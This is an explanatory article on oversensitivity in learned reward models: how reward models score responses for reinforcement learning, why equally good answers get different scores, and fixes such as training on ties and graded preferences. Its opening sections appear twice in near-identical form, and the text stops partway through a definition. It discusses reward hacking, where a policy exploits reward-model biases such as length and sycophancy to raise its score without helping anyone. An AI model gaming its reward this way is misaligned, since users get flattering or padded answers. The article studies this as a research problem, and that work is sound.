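# Oversensitivity in learned reward models

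## Reward models, policy training and equally good responses

A reward model is a trained model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to measure how good the response is. AI developers use reward models to train language models by reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

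An oversensitive reward model gives different scores to equally good responses, and training then pushes the language model toward whichever scored higher. Viswanathan and colleagues introduced the term "oversensitivity" in June 2026 in *Discretizing Reward Models*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and Meta.

### Verifiable and learned rewards

Some tasks need no reward model. If a maths problem has a known result and the language model puts its final answer in an agreed place, such as a box, a short program can check it. A compiler can run code against test cases. The Chinese company DeepSeek used such checks to train the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and added an equally weighted reward for keeping to the required format. Researchers call such rewards rule-based or verifiable, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025). Verifiable rewards are usually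 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

Nobody can write a program that checks whether a condolence letter is correct. Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026), in *ODRPO*, name long-form question answering and open-ended instruction following as tasks with no fixed correct answer to check against. DeepSeek divides tasks in a similar way. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rules wherever a rule could judge the answer, and a reward model for tasks like creative writing. For *DeepSeek-R1*, the company did not use reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found these models easy to exploit in large training runs, but it still used them for general requests.

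The typical reward model returns a real number, such as 3.217, with no threshold above which a response counts as correct. Some developers instead prompt a general-purpose language model, rather than a specially trained one, to grade each response, for instance from 1 to 10. These scores are coarser but still much finer than pass or fail.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the standard procedure into getting a reward model and then training the language model against it.

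The reward model learns from comparisons in which people, or other language models, label the better of two responses to a prompt "chosen" and the other "rejected". Developers usually then fit the reward model so that the gap between its two scores predicts which response won (the Bradley-Terry model of preferences), as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) describe in *RewardBench 2*. For the helpfulness part of *DeepSeek-R1*, an earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, with the order of the responses shuffled to cancel any bias toward the first or second place, and DeepSeek averaged the results. The company kept only the 66,000 pairs whose average scores differed by more than 1, so the reward model's training data excluded near-ties.

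The policy is the language model being trained. Given a prompt, it defines a probability distribution over responses, making some likely and others very unlikely. In each round of training, the algorithm samples several responses from the policy, gets a score for each, and slightly changes the policy's parameters.

How it changes them depends on the advantage, meaning how far a response's reward lies above or below some baseline. A positive advantage makes the response more likely next time and a negative one makes it less likely. The older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second large model to supply the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which takes the average score of the other responses to the same prompt, together with the response itself, as the baseline. For a group of G responses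 with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, the typical distance of the group's rewards from their mean. *COPO* (2025) puts the effect in plain terms: training encourages samples above the group average and discourages samples below it. GRPO remains in current use; *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), from October, adopts it with a small constant added to the denominator, which avoids a division by zero when all the rewards agree.

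If a policy makes four attempts at a maths problem, two right and two wrong, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Subtracting the mean (0.5) and dividing by the standard deviation (also 0.5) gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training reinforces the two right answers equally, however differently they read. If all four attempts are right, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, a known weakness that *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) describes as optimization stalling.

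Left alone, this procedure can carry the policy a long way from the model it started as. Developers therefore usually charge it for the distance. The full objective, in the form that Razin and colleagues give (with β for the weight that they write as λ), is to maximize

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta \,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

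Here x is a prompt, y a response, r the reward score, π the policy and π_ref the starting model. The first term is the policy's average score, and the second is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities become more different. A large β keeps the policy close to the starting model. The choice of β varies considerably in practice. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, and the first stage of reinforcement learning in *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001.

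This objective does not include a response's true utility, meaning how good the response really is. Developers hope that true utility rises with the score. Reward hacking occurs when the score rises but true utility stays flat or falls. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality reward models and found that biases related to length, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and overconfidence persist despite earlier work on them. A policy can exploit any of these biases to earn reward without helping anyone. In the second stage of reinforcement learning for *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek used learned, preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking.

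### Several good answers and one ranking

Malik and colleagues give the everyday example "Name a color of the rainbow," which has seven correct answers. A rule that checks the reply against a list gives all seven a 1. A reward model computes a real number from the text of each reply, and different texts almost never get exactly the same number. So it scores either "red" or "green" higher for no reason a user would recognize.

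The same thing happens with wording. In a demonstration in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), a reward model scored several answers to "What is the capital of Italy?" and gave "Rome" a higher final score than "It is Rome". One could defend that ranking because the shorter reply wastes no words, or object that nobody asking the question would care. Calling a reward model oversensitive requires first judging that two responses are equally good, which is much easier for the colours of the rainbow than for two essays.

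Oversensitivity is the probability that a reward model gives two responses judged equally good for the same prompt scores that differ by more than a set tolerance, ε. The tolerance is the largest gap at which two scores still count as tied. Without it, nearly every continuous reward model would count as oversensitive because of differences in the last decimal place.

Viswanathan and colleagues claim that many popular reward models are oversensitive, and that a reward model can look perfect and still be badly oversensitive. Suppose the task is to name a color in the rainbow, and a reward model scores "red" at 5, "green" at 3 and "brown", which is incorrect, at 1. Both correct answers score higher than the incorrect one, so a test that only compares correct with incorrect answers would not reveal a problem. Yet the two correct answers are equally good, and the gap between them is as large as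 the gap between "green" and "brown". The researchers also claim that training on such scores can produce bad policies, and that merging nearby scores into a few levels (discretization) reduces the damage. In a short note that accompanied the paper, its first author was more cautious, offering oversensitivity as a potential explanation for why some reward models that imitate human preferences almost perfectly are very bad at guiding reinforcement learning.

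The concern predates the term "oversensitivity". A year earlier, Malik and colleagues had built a set of 102 prompts called "Ties", including the rainbow question, to test whether reward models have strong or arbitrary preferences among equivalent correct answers. They were concerned about diversity, because if the reward gaps among correct answers are bigger than the gap between correct and incorrect ones, training pushes the policy harder towards repeating one favoured answer than towards being correct.

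### Misranking and random noise

Oversensitivity is easy to confuse with misranking, where a worse response gets the higher score. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy used a language model to search automatically for biases in reward models, and found examples of both in the widely used Skywork-V2-8B. It often gave higher scores to responses with hallucinated (made-up) content, which is misranking because such content makes a response worse. It also often favored responses with redundant spacing. This is oversensitivity if the extra space makes no difference to the reader, but mild misranking if it makes the text slightly more annoying to read. I don't expect the line between the two to be sharp in practice.

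## Reward models, policy training and equally good responses

A reward model is a trained model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that estimates how good the response is. AI developers use reward models to train language models by reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

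An oversensitive reward model gives different scores to equally good responses, and training then pushes the language model toward whichever scored higher. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2026), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and Meta, introduced the term "oversensitivity" in June 2026.

### Verifiable and learned rewards

Some tasks need no reward model. If a maths problem has a known result and the language model puts its final answer in an agreed place, such as a box, a short program can check it. A compiler can run code against test cases. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model this way, with a second, equally weighted reward for following the required format. Researchers call such rewards rule-based or verifiable, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025). A verifiable reward is usually 1 for a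 pass and 0 for a fail.

Nobody can write a program that checks whether a condolence letter is correct. *ODRPO* (Patel, Wang and Dhillon, 2026) names long-form question answering and open-ended instruction following as tasks that have no fixed correct answer. DeepSeek has divided tasks in a similar way. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rules wherever a rule could judge the response, and a reward model for tasks like creative writing. For *DeepSeek-R1*, the company didn't use reward models on reasoning tasks, because it had found them open to exploitation in large training runs, but it still used them for general requests.

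A typical reward model returns a real number, such as 3.217, with no threshold above which a response counts as correct. Instead of training a reward model, some developers prompt a general-purpose language model to grade each response, for instance from 1 to 10. These scores are coarser but still much finer than pass or fail.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the standard procedure into getting a reward model and then training the language model against it.

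A reward model learns from comparisons. People or language models look at two responses to the same prompt and label the better one "chosen" and the other "rejected". Developers then usually fit the reward model so that the gap between its two scores predicts which response won, an approach called the Bradley-Terry model of preferences (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025, *RewardBench 2*). For the helpfulness part of *DeepSeek-R1*, an earlier DeepSeek model compared the responses. It judged each pair four times, with the order shuffled to offset any bias toward the first or second place, and DeepSeek averaged the four verdicts. The company kept only the 66,000 pairs whose scores differed by more than 1, which removed the near-ties from the reward model's training data.

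The policy is the language model being trained. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to each possible response. In each round of training, the algorithm samples several responses from the policy, gets a score for each, and changes the policy's parameters slightly.

How it changes them depends on the advantage, meaning how far a response's reward lies above or below some baseline. A positive advantage makes the response more likely next time and a negative one makes it less likely. An older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second large model to supply the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average score. For a group of G responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response *i* is

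$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, the typical distance of the group's rewards from their mean. *COPO* (2025) puts the effect in plain terms: training encourages samples above the group average and discourages samples below it. GRPO remains in current use. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), from October, adopts it with a small constant added to the denominator, which avoids a division by zero when all the rewards agree.

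Suppose a policy attempts a maths problem four times and gets two right and two wrong, with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The two right answers get the same advantage, no matter how different their wording is. If all four attempts are right, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) aims to address this weakness.

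Left alone, this procedure can carry the policy a long way from the model it started as. Developers therefore usually charge it for the distance. The full objective, in the form that Razin and colleagues give (with β for the weight that they write as λ), is to maximize

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta \,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

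Here x is a prompt, y a response, r the reward score, π the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model. The first term is the average score that the policy earns. The second is the KL penalty, which uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy and the starting model. This divergence is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. A large β keeps the policy close to the starting model. The choice of β varies a good deal in practice. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, and the first stage of reinforcement learning in *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001.

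This objective doesn't include a response's true utility, meaning how good it really is. Developers hope that true utility rises with the score. When the score rises but true utility stays flat or falls, researchers call it reward hacking. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and overconfidence persist despite earlier work on them. A policy can earn reward from any of these without helping anyone. In the second stage of reinforcement learning for *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek used learned, preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it found that more steps with them might lead to reward hacking.

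### Several good answers and one ranking

Malik and colleagues give the example of "Name a color of the rainbow," a request with seven correct answers. A rule that checks the reply against a list gives all seven a 1. A reward model computes a real number from the text of each reply, and different texts almost never get exactly the same number. So either "red" or "green" will score higher, for no reason a user would recognize.

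Reward models can also give different scores to the same answer worded differently. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) demonstrates this with the question "What is the capital of Italy?", for which a reward model gave "Rome" a higher final score than "It is Rome". One could defend that ranking because the shorter reply wastes no words, or argue that nobody asking the question would care. Calling a reward model oversensitive requires first judging that two responses are equally good, which is much easier for the colours of the rainbow than for two essays.

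Oversensitivity is the probability that two responses to the same prompt, judged equally good, get scores that differ by more than a set tolerance, ε. Scores that differ by ε or less count as tied. Without this tolerance, nearly every continuous reward model would count as oversensitive because of differences in the last decimal place.

Viswanathan and colleagues claim that many popular reward models are oversensitive, and that a model can be badly oversensitive even if it ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one. Suppose the task is to name a color of the rainbow, and a reward model scores "red" at 5, "green" at 3 and "brown", which is incorrect, at 1. The model would pass a test that only compares correct with incorrect answers, but it separates two equally good answers, "red" and "green", by as much as it separates "green" from "brown". They also claim that training on such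 scores can produce bad policies, and that discretization, which replaces continuous scores with a few levels, leads to less reward hacking. In a short note on the paper, Viswanathan was more cautious, calling oversensitivity a "potential explanation" for why some reward models that imitate human preferences almost perfectly are very bad at guiding reinforcement learning.

The concern predates the term "oversensitivity". A year earlier, Malik and colleagues built a set of 102 prompts called "Ties", which includes the rainbow question, to test whether reward models show strong or arbitrary preferences among equivalent correct answers. They were partly concerned about diversity. If the score gaps among correct answers are larger than the gap between correct and incorrect ones, training may do more to make the policy repeat one high-scoring answer than to make it correct.

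### Misranking and random noise

Oversensitivity is easy to confuse with misranking, where a worse response gets the higher score. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, who used a language model to search automatically for biases in reward models, found apparent examples of both in one leading system, Skywork-V2-8B. It often gave higher scores to responses with hallucinated content, which is misranking because made-up material makes a response worse. It also often favored responses with redundant spacing. This is oversensitivity if the extra space makes no difference to the reader, but mild misranking if it makes the text slightly more annoying to read. In practice, the two will often be hard to tell apart.

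Random noise is a separate problem, and it mostly affects language models that developers prompt to act as judges. Such a judge may give the same response a 7 one time and an 8 the next. Patel and colleagues measured this on 1,000 prompts. For each prompt, they generated eight responses and had one judge grade every response 16 times on a scale from 1 to 10. They then computed Kendall's W, a statistic that equals 1 when all 16 rounds rank the eight responses identically and falls toward 0 as the rankings stop agreeing. The median was 0.614, well below the 0.9 that they conjecture stable training needs. Some of that disagreement may arise because one model's eight answers to the same prompt are often about equally good, so small changes in the grades can change their ranking.

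Other judges are much steadier. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge decided whether written solutions met the items of a rubric. Over ten repeats on ten fixed solutions, its verdicts agreed at a rate of 0.983. Ten solutions is a small sample, and an agreement rate is not comparable with Kendall's W. Still, it makes sense that judgments on specific rubric items vary less than an overall grade out of ten.

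Averaging many grades of the same response reduces random noise, though Patel and colleagues consider it too expensive at scale. It doesn't reduce oversensitivity, because a conventional reward model gives the same text the same score every time. If it scores "red" above "green" once, it does so in every round of training, which consistently pushes the policy toward "red" even though "red" is no better.

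### The case for continuous scores

Fine-grained scores are still useful, most obviously because they allow partial credit. If a user asks for a travel plan that meets five conditions, a plan that meets four is better than a plan that meets one, but a strict pass-or-fail reward gives both a 0. Patel and colleagues list partial scoring as an advantage of AI judges because it gives the policy a more detailed signal to learn from.

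Fine-grained scores also help distinguish among acceptable responses. If four cover letters are all acceptable and one is excellent, pass-or-fail scoring gives each a 1. Every advantage is then zero, so training does not push the policy toward letters like the best one. A reward model that can tell good from excellent provides that push. *DeepSeekMath* points out that GRPO also varies how strongly it reinforces a response according to the size of its reward, which a simpler method that only sorts answers into right and wrong cannot do.

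Razin and colleagues prove that when a reward model barely separates the responses that the policy is likely to produce, training becomes extremely slow, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. This is an obstacle for anyone who wants to flatten scores. But they measure separation by the variance of the scores, which includes gaps between equally good responses as well as gaps between good and bad ones. The proof shows that training needs differences in score, and a reward model can supply plenty of them by giving equally good responses different scores.

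## Why training gives equally good responses different scores

Reward models give equally good responses different scores mostly because of their training data. Developers drop tied pairs or make annotators pick a winner, few people judge each pair, and annotators have shared tastes and conflicting aims. The usual training loss doesn't require different scores. If annotators split evenly between two responses, the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal.

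### The Bradley-Terry loss and its optimum

The Bradley-Terry model turns a score gap into a probability. If response *a* scores $r_a$ and response *b* scores $r_b$, it predicts that *a* wins the comparison with probability $\sigma(r_a - r_b)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed winners as probable as possible, which means minimizing

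$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}})$$

averaged over the labelled pairs.

Suppose one annotator compares "red" and "green" once and picks "red". The loss is 0.69 if the two responses score the same, 0.13 if "red" scores 2 points higher and under 0.01 if it scores 5 points higher. The loss never reaches zero, so widening the gap always lowers it further, although the gradient shrinks quickly.

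Now suppose many annotators judge the same pair and a share *p* of them pick "red". Writing Δ for the gap between the two scores, the average loss is

$$L(\Delta) = -p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

Its slope is $\sigma(\Delta) - p$, which is zero when $\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The optimal gap is therefore about 2.20 for a 90/10 split, about 0.41 for a 60/40 split, and zero for an even split.

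So a reward model could learn to give equally good responses the same score, given enough labels and annotators with no systematic preference between the responses. But the model uses the same parameters for every pair, so whatever it learns from one pair also changes its scores for others.

### Missing ties and single labels

Training pairs labelled "chosen" and "rejected" cannot record a tie. Some developers discard pairs in which one response is only slightly preferred. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives Meta's Llama 3 as an example. Its annotators could mark a response as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. The Llama team kept only the pairs in the top two levels, which it merged. DeepSeek's filter for *DeepSeek-R1* had much the same effect.

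Discarding ties leaves nothing in training to keep the two scores in a tied pair close, although it also stops the pair from pushing them apart. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) points out that, in reward models for AI-generated video, a loss computed only on winners and losers doesn't constrain how widely scores vary among the good samples. The reward model scores those samples by whichever features helped it separate winners from losers elsewhere.

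For example, suppose the better answers in a dataset are usually longer because they cover more of the question. A reward model that gives points for length will order most pairs in that dataset correctly. But when two answers are equally complete and one is padded, it will score the padded one higher, even if no annotator ever preferred padding.

Other developers keep pairs of nearly equal quality and make annotators choose between them, which produces unreliable labels. Lian and colleagues had five annotators label some of their videos in two ways. The annotators agreed 77% of the time when they judged one video at a time as a pass or a fail, but only 55% of the time when they compared two videos. The comparison task offered more possible answers, which probably explains some of the difference, but Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was also lower for comparisons (0.35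 against 0.49).

Collecting more labels per pair helps less than one might expect. If two responses are equally good and each annotator picks one at random, a single label always produces a winner. Three labels can't tie either, and they're unanimous a quarter of the time. Even ten labels split 5–5 only about 25% of the time.

Random errors partly cancel out because the reward model uses the same parameters for every pair. If the labels for tied pairs are random, the longer response is preferred about as often as the shorter one, so the model learns no overall preference for length. A large reward model might still memorize individual pairs, but there's little reason to expect this to affect its scores for new responses. Label noise alone is therefore a weak explanation for score gaps that follow a pattern.

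### Shared preferences for length, tone and familiar wording

Preferences that annotators share explain these gaps better than random label noise does, because they don't cancel out. Suppose annotators compare 10,000 pairs of equally good responses and pick the longer one 55% of the time. A reward model that can detect which response is longer minimizes its training loss by scoring the longer one higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.20. If the labels were coin flips, the same calculation would typically give a gap of about 0.02 in either direction. More data would shrink the 0.02 gap toward zero but would not change the 0.20 gap.

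*Discretizing Reward Models* makes the same distinction. It treats the variation in score among equally good responses as a function of the prompt and the response, which another model can learn. A policy that samples many responses can learn that longer ones score higher.

There is decent evidence that reward models pick up such preferences. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied an open-source reward model trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 160,000 response pairs that Anthropic published to teach helpfulness and harmlessness. They had GPT-4 Turbo tag each text for those two qualities and for 17 features that the dataset was not meant to teach, including eloquence and positive sentiment. They then estimated how many points each feature was worth with the others held fixed.

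Harmlessness was worth 2.09 points and eloquence 0.81. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 0.81-point gap means the more eloquent text should win 69% of comparisons against a text with otherwise identical tags. An earlier version of the reward model, which had not trained on HH-RLHF, gave eloquence 1.40 points. Training on data with a clearer purpose reduced the preference for eloquence but didn't remove it. When Revel and colleagues rewrote texts to sound more positive, the reward model disagreed with the human labels more often.

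These numbers measure oversensitivity only indirectly, because two texts with the same yes-or-no helpfulness tag can differ in how helpful they are, and some readers reasonably value eloquence. Still, 0.81 points is a lot for a feature that models were not supposed to learn from the dataset.

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, used the same dataset to study what predicts the annotators' choices. They trained ten language models to pick the winner from the text alone, and all of them scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding four simple measurements (response length, toxicity, whether the response was a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt) raised the best score to 0.84. Toxicity and refusals can matter to quality, so this doesn't show that annotators were choosing on superficial grounds. They also found that each measurement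 had a weak effect by itself and that the combinations mattered more. If that holds generally, correcting a reward model for length alone would leave most of the problem in place.

Typicality bias, a preference for text that reads like text one has seen before, could have a similar effect. One way to model it is to add to the score a small multiple, α, of the response's log-probability under a language model. Suppose the model is ten times as likely to write "red" as "indigo" when asked for a color of the rainbow. With α at 0.1, "red" scores 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23 points, higher than "indigo", though both are equally correct. The size of α has to be measured, but any positive value favors the answers that language models already give most often.

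### Annotators with different aims

Some score gaps come from pooling the preferences of people who want different things. *Discretizing Reward Models* names "hidden context" as a potential cause of oversensitivity and credits Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) with a method for identifying it. Hidden context is information that influenced an annotator's choice but doesn't appear in the training data.

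If a prompt asks how to treat a sprained ankle, six in ten annotators might picture a worried patient and choose the short answer, while the other four picture a nursing student and choose the detailed one. Training loss is then lowest when the reward model scores the short answer 0.41 higher. That gap reflects how many annotators pictured a patient, and neither answer is better until we know who is asking.

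The score gap doesn't reflect how strongly the labelers felt. If the six had only a slight preference and the four thought the short answer was useless, the labels would be the same, and so would the gap. If the two groups were the same size, the optimal scores would be equal, just as if everyone had found the answers interchangeable. Whether answers that divide labelers this way should count as "equally good" depends on how one defines true utility.

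HH-RLHF probably contains conflicts of this kind. Oprea and Bâra note that some annotators prefer a strict refusal of a risky request, while others prefer a more helpful redirection. The results in *SEAL* are consistent with this. After training on HH-RLHF, the reward model still ordered 26% of the pairs differently from the human labels. *SEAL* also compared those labels with GPT-4 Turbo's judgments about which response was more helpful or harmless. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the humans on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ordered as the humans did both before and after training, and on 34% of the pairs that the reward model ordered the other way both times.

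Revel and colleagues attribute some of this to ambiguous pairs in the dataset. GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model may also share biases that the annotators didn't have, and the agreement rates can't separate the two explanations.

Siththaranjan and colleagues addressed hidden context by learning a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single number. A wide distribution can be a sign that people disagree about a response, which developers can't see from an average score.

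### Training on tied pairs

The most direct fix is to keep the tied pairs and train the reward model to score them equally. One way is to count a tie as half a win for each response, which means setting *p* to 0.5 in the loss above. The loss for that pair is then lowest when the two scores are equal, however few people judged it.

Lian and colleagues tried this with video. Their annotators marked single videos as pass or fail on criteria such as whether bodies looked deformed. Every passing video beat every failing one, and two passing videos counted as a tie, even if they came from different prompts. The training set had 350,000 pairs with a winner and 150,000 ties. The researchers trained one reward model with the ties and one without, then used each to train HunyuanVideo, a video generator, with a version of GRPO.

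The two reward models were almost equally accurate, at 78.3% when trained with ties and 77.6% without, but the generators trained with them differed more. On a benchmark of how realistic the people in the videos look, the untrained generator scored 0.843. Training raised this to 0.869 with the ordinary reward model and 0.900 with the one trained on ties. The motion quality score rose from −0.10 to 0.17 and 0.33, respectively. Lian and colleagues attribute the difference to smaller advantages for the top-ranked videos in each group, which kept a few outliers from dominating training.

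This is good evidence that ties help, but it has limits. Most of the improvement in realism came from one component, whether a person's identity stays consistent through the video (0.786 to 0.860), while anatomy barely changed. Each result is a single figure without error bars, and the extra 150,000 pairs may have helped only because they added more data. However, a second reward model with a simpler design showed a similar improvement in realism, from 0.867 to 0.886.

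An older approach treats a tie as a third possible outcome. The Rao-Kupper model extends Bradley-Terry with a parameter *k*, which is at least 1. Again writing Δ for the gap $r_a - r_b$, the probabilities are

$$P(a \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\Delta - \ln k), \qquad P(b \text{ wins}) = \sigma(-\Delta - \ln k)$$

and a tie takes whatever probability remains. If *k* is 1, ties have probability zero and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. If *k* is 5 and the scores are equal, each response wins with probability 1/6 and a tie has probability 2/3. At a gap of ln 5, about 1.61, the higher-scoring response wins half the time, a tie has probability 46%, and the lower-scoring response wins only 4% of the time. A tie label has its lowest loss at a gap of zero, so training on it pulls the two scores together. A win label still has no finite optimum.

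In *Reward Lightning*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) used this tie model, with *k* set to 5, for another video reward model. They write that the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss often gives tied pairs sizeable score gaps, and that the tie model clusters those gaps near zero. But they didn't test how much the tie model contributed to their results.

They did test a remedy for the missing optimum on win labels. Their data included easy pairs, such as a real video against a generated one, and the reward model could keep widening the gap on these by relying on superficial artifacts. So for easy pairs, they capped the gap that counted toward the loss at a running average of the gaps on hard pairs. Without the cap, accuracy on a benchmark of video preferences fell from 72.2% to 62.2%. The drop suggests that reward models can learn irrelevant features from pairs with an obvious winner as well as from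 closely matched pairs.

### Graded preferences

Annotators often say how much better one response is, and training can use this. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes several of the simplest methods, which adjust the Bradley-Terry loss by hand. Llama 2's developers subtracted a margin from the score gap, ranging from 3 for "significantly better" down to 0 for "negligibly better". HelpSteer2's developers multiplied the loss by up to 3 for strong preferences. With either change, the loss for a weak preference still has no finite optimum, so enough training on a single such label pushes the two scores apart without limit.

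Fractional labels fix this. Liu and colleagues give "slightly better" a label of 0.75, for example, which makes the optimal reward gap ln 3, about 1.10, while a tie gets 0.5. They also propose defining the labels for annotators, so that "slightly better" means "75% of people would prefer this one". In their experiments, finer labels produced more accurate reward models on both familiar and new kinds of data. Replacing some untied pairs with tied ones, while keeping the total number of training pairs fixed, also helped up to a point.

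Their theory assumes what they call the wisdom of the crowd, meaning that each annotator may be wrong but the labels average out to the preference of the whole population. They illustrate it with a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox and their average was off by one pound. Averaging reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a taste that the crowd shares, because the population's preference is itself the target. If 60% of people like longer answers for no good reason, the reward model is supposed to learn that preference.

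Afsharrad and colleagues learn the boundaries between preference levels from the data instead of setting them by hand. They divide score gaps into bands, with a middle band for approximately equal responses and bands on each side for stronger preferences. With three outcomes and boundaries at −ln *k* and +ln *k*, their probabilistic version is the Rao-Kupper model. They report results as good as or better than those of hand-adjusted methods on chat, reasoning and safety tasks, and about 85% of their predictions on new data fell within one level of the annotators' rating. That is a loose standard for this purpose, because a prediction can meet it while mistaking a tie for a slight preference.

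All of this requires annotators to record ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reported benefits from modelling ties but had no human-labelled data that contained them, and described such data as expensive and slow to collect.

### Splitting a tie into two opposed labels

*EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) handles ties differently. Its reward model scores edited images, and annotators gave each image one rating from 1 to 4 for how well it followed the instruction and another for how good it looked. Two images can tie overall because one followed the instruction better while the other looked better. Wu and colleagues enter such a pair in the training data twice, once with each image as the winner. They argue that this teaches the reward model about trade-offs that would be lost with a single "tie" label.

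With the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, the two opposed labels would have the same effect as one tie label with twice the weight, and the optimal gap between the scores would be zero. *EditReward* uses a loss in which the reward model predicts an uncertainty along with each score. The model can therefore also fit the opposed labels by raising the uncertainty and leaving the average scores apart. If a developer then trains a policy on the average scores alone, the gap will still be there.

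Wu and colleagues report that splitting ties made the training curve smoother and gains on held-out data steadier. Neither result shows whether the tied images ended up with similar scores. The method also needs separate ratings for each quality, and it applies only to ties in which each image is rated higher on one of them.

### The cost of false ties

Training on ties works only if the pairs are tied. If 80% of people would prefer one response to another, the optimal gap between the two scores is ln 4, or 1.39. If half of the training labels for such pairs are "tie", the average label drops from 0.80 to 0.65 and the optimal gap falls to 0.62. The reward model still scores the better response higher, but the pair would now count as tied under a tolerance of 0.7.

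Annotation rules can easily create false ties. Cheng and colleagues had annotators rate videos from 1 to 3 on three qualities, and gave visual quality half the weight of each of the other two. They called a pair tied if the weighted totals differed by 1 or less. Under that rule, a video with excellent visuals ties with one whose visuals are only acceptable if their other ratings match.

Lian and colleagues left out ties between failing videos because one failure can be much worse than another. When they added 150,000 of these ties and switched to a loss that treats a tie as a third outcome, the reward model's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 77.8%. The video generator's realism score fell from 0.900 to 0.870, and its motion score fell from 0.33 to 0.07. These drops fit their argument about false ties, but they changed the data and the loss together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

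They also suggest a test for ties, which is that two passing videos should count as tied only if any remaining difference in quality is negligible. They advise against making ties where the difference may be larger because "pass" only means "above some threshold". Many qualities of written responses, such as persuasiveness, would fail this test.

Another of their experiments shows that training can flatten scores too much. They added a second loss that trained the reward model to classify videos as pass or fail, which tends to push scores toward two values. Accuracy barely changed (78.3% against 78.5%), but the average gap between passing and failing videos shrank from 3.72 to 2.97. The generator trained on those scores scored only 0.12 on motion, compared with 0.33 without the extra loss.

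## Measuring discriminative ability and specificity separately

A reward model can miss a real difference between two responses, and it can also be oversensitive, scoring equally good responses differently. Accuracy, the usual measure, combines these errors when a dataset contains ties and ignores oversensitivity when it doesn't. Measuring them separately requires two probabilities, one for each error, and a tolerance for small score differences. The hardest part is deciding which responses are equally good.

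### Definitions

Take two responses *a* and *b* to the same prompt, with scores r(a) and r(b) and true utilities u(a) and u(b). Discriminative ability is the probability that the better response scores higher by more than the tolerance:

$$D(\varepsilon) = P\big[\,r(a) - r(b) > \varepsilon \;\big|\; u(a) > u(b)\,\big]$$

Specificity is the probability that two equally good responses get scores within the tolerance:

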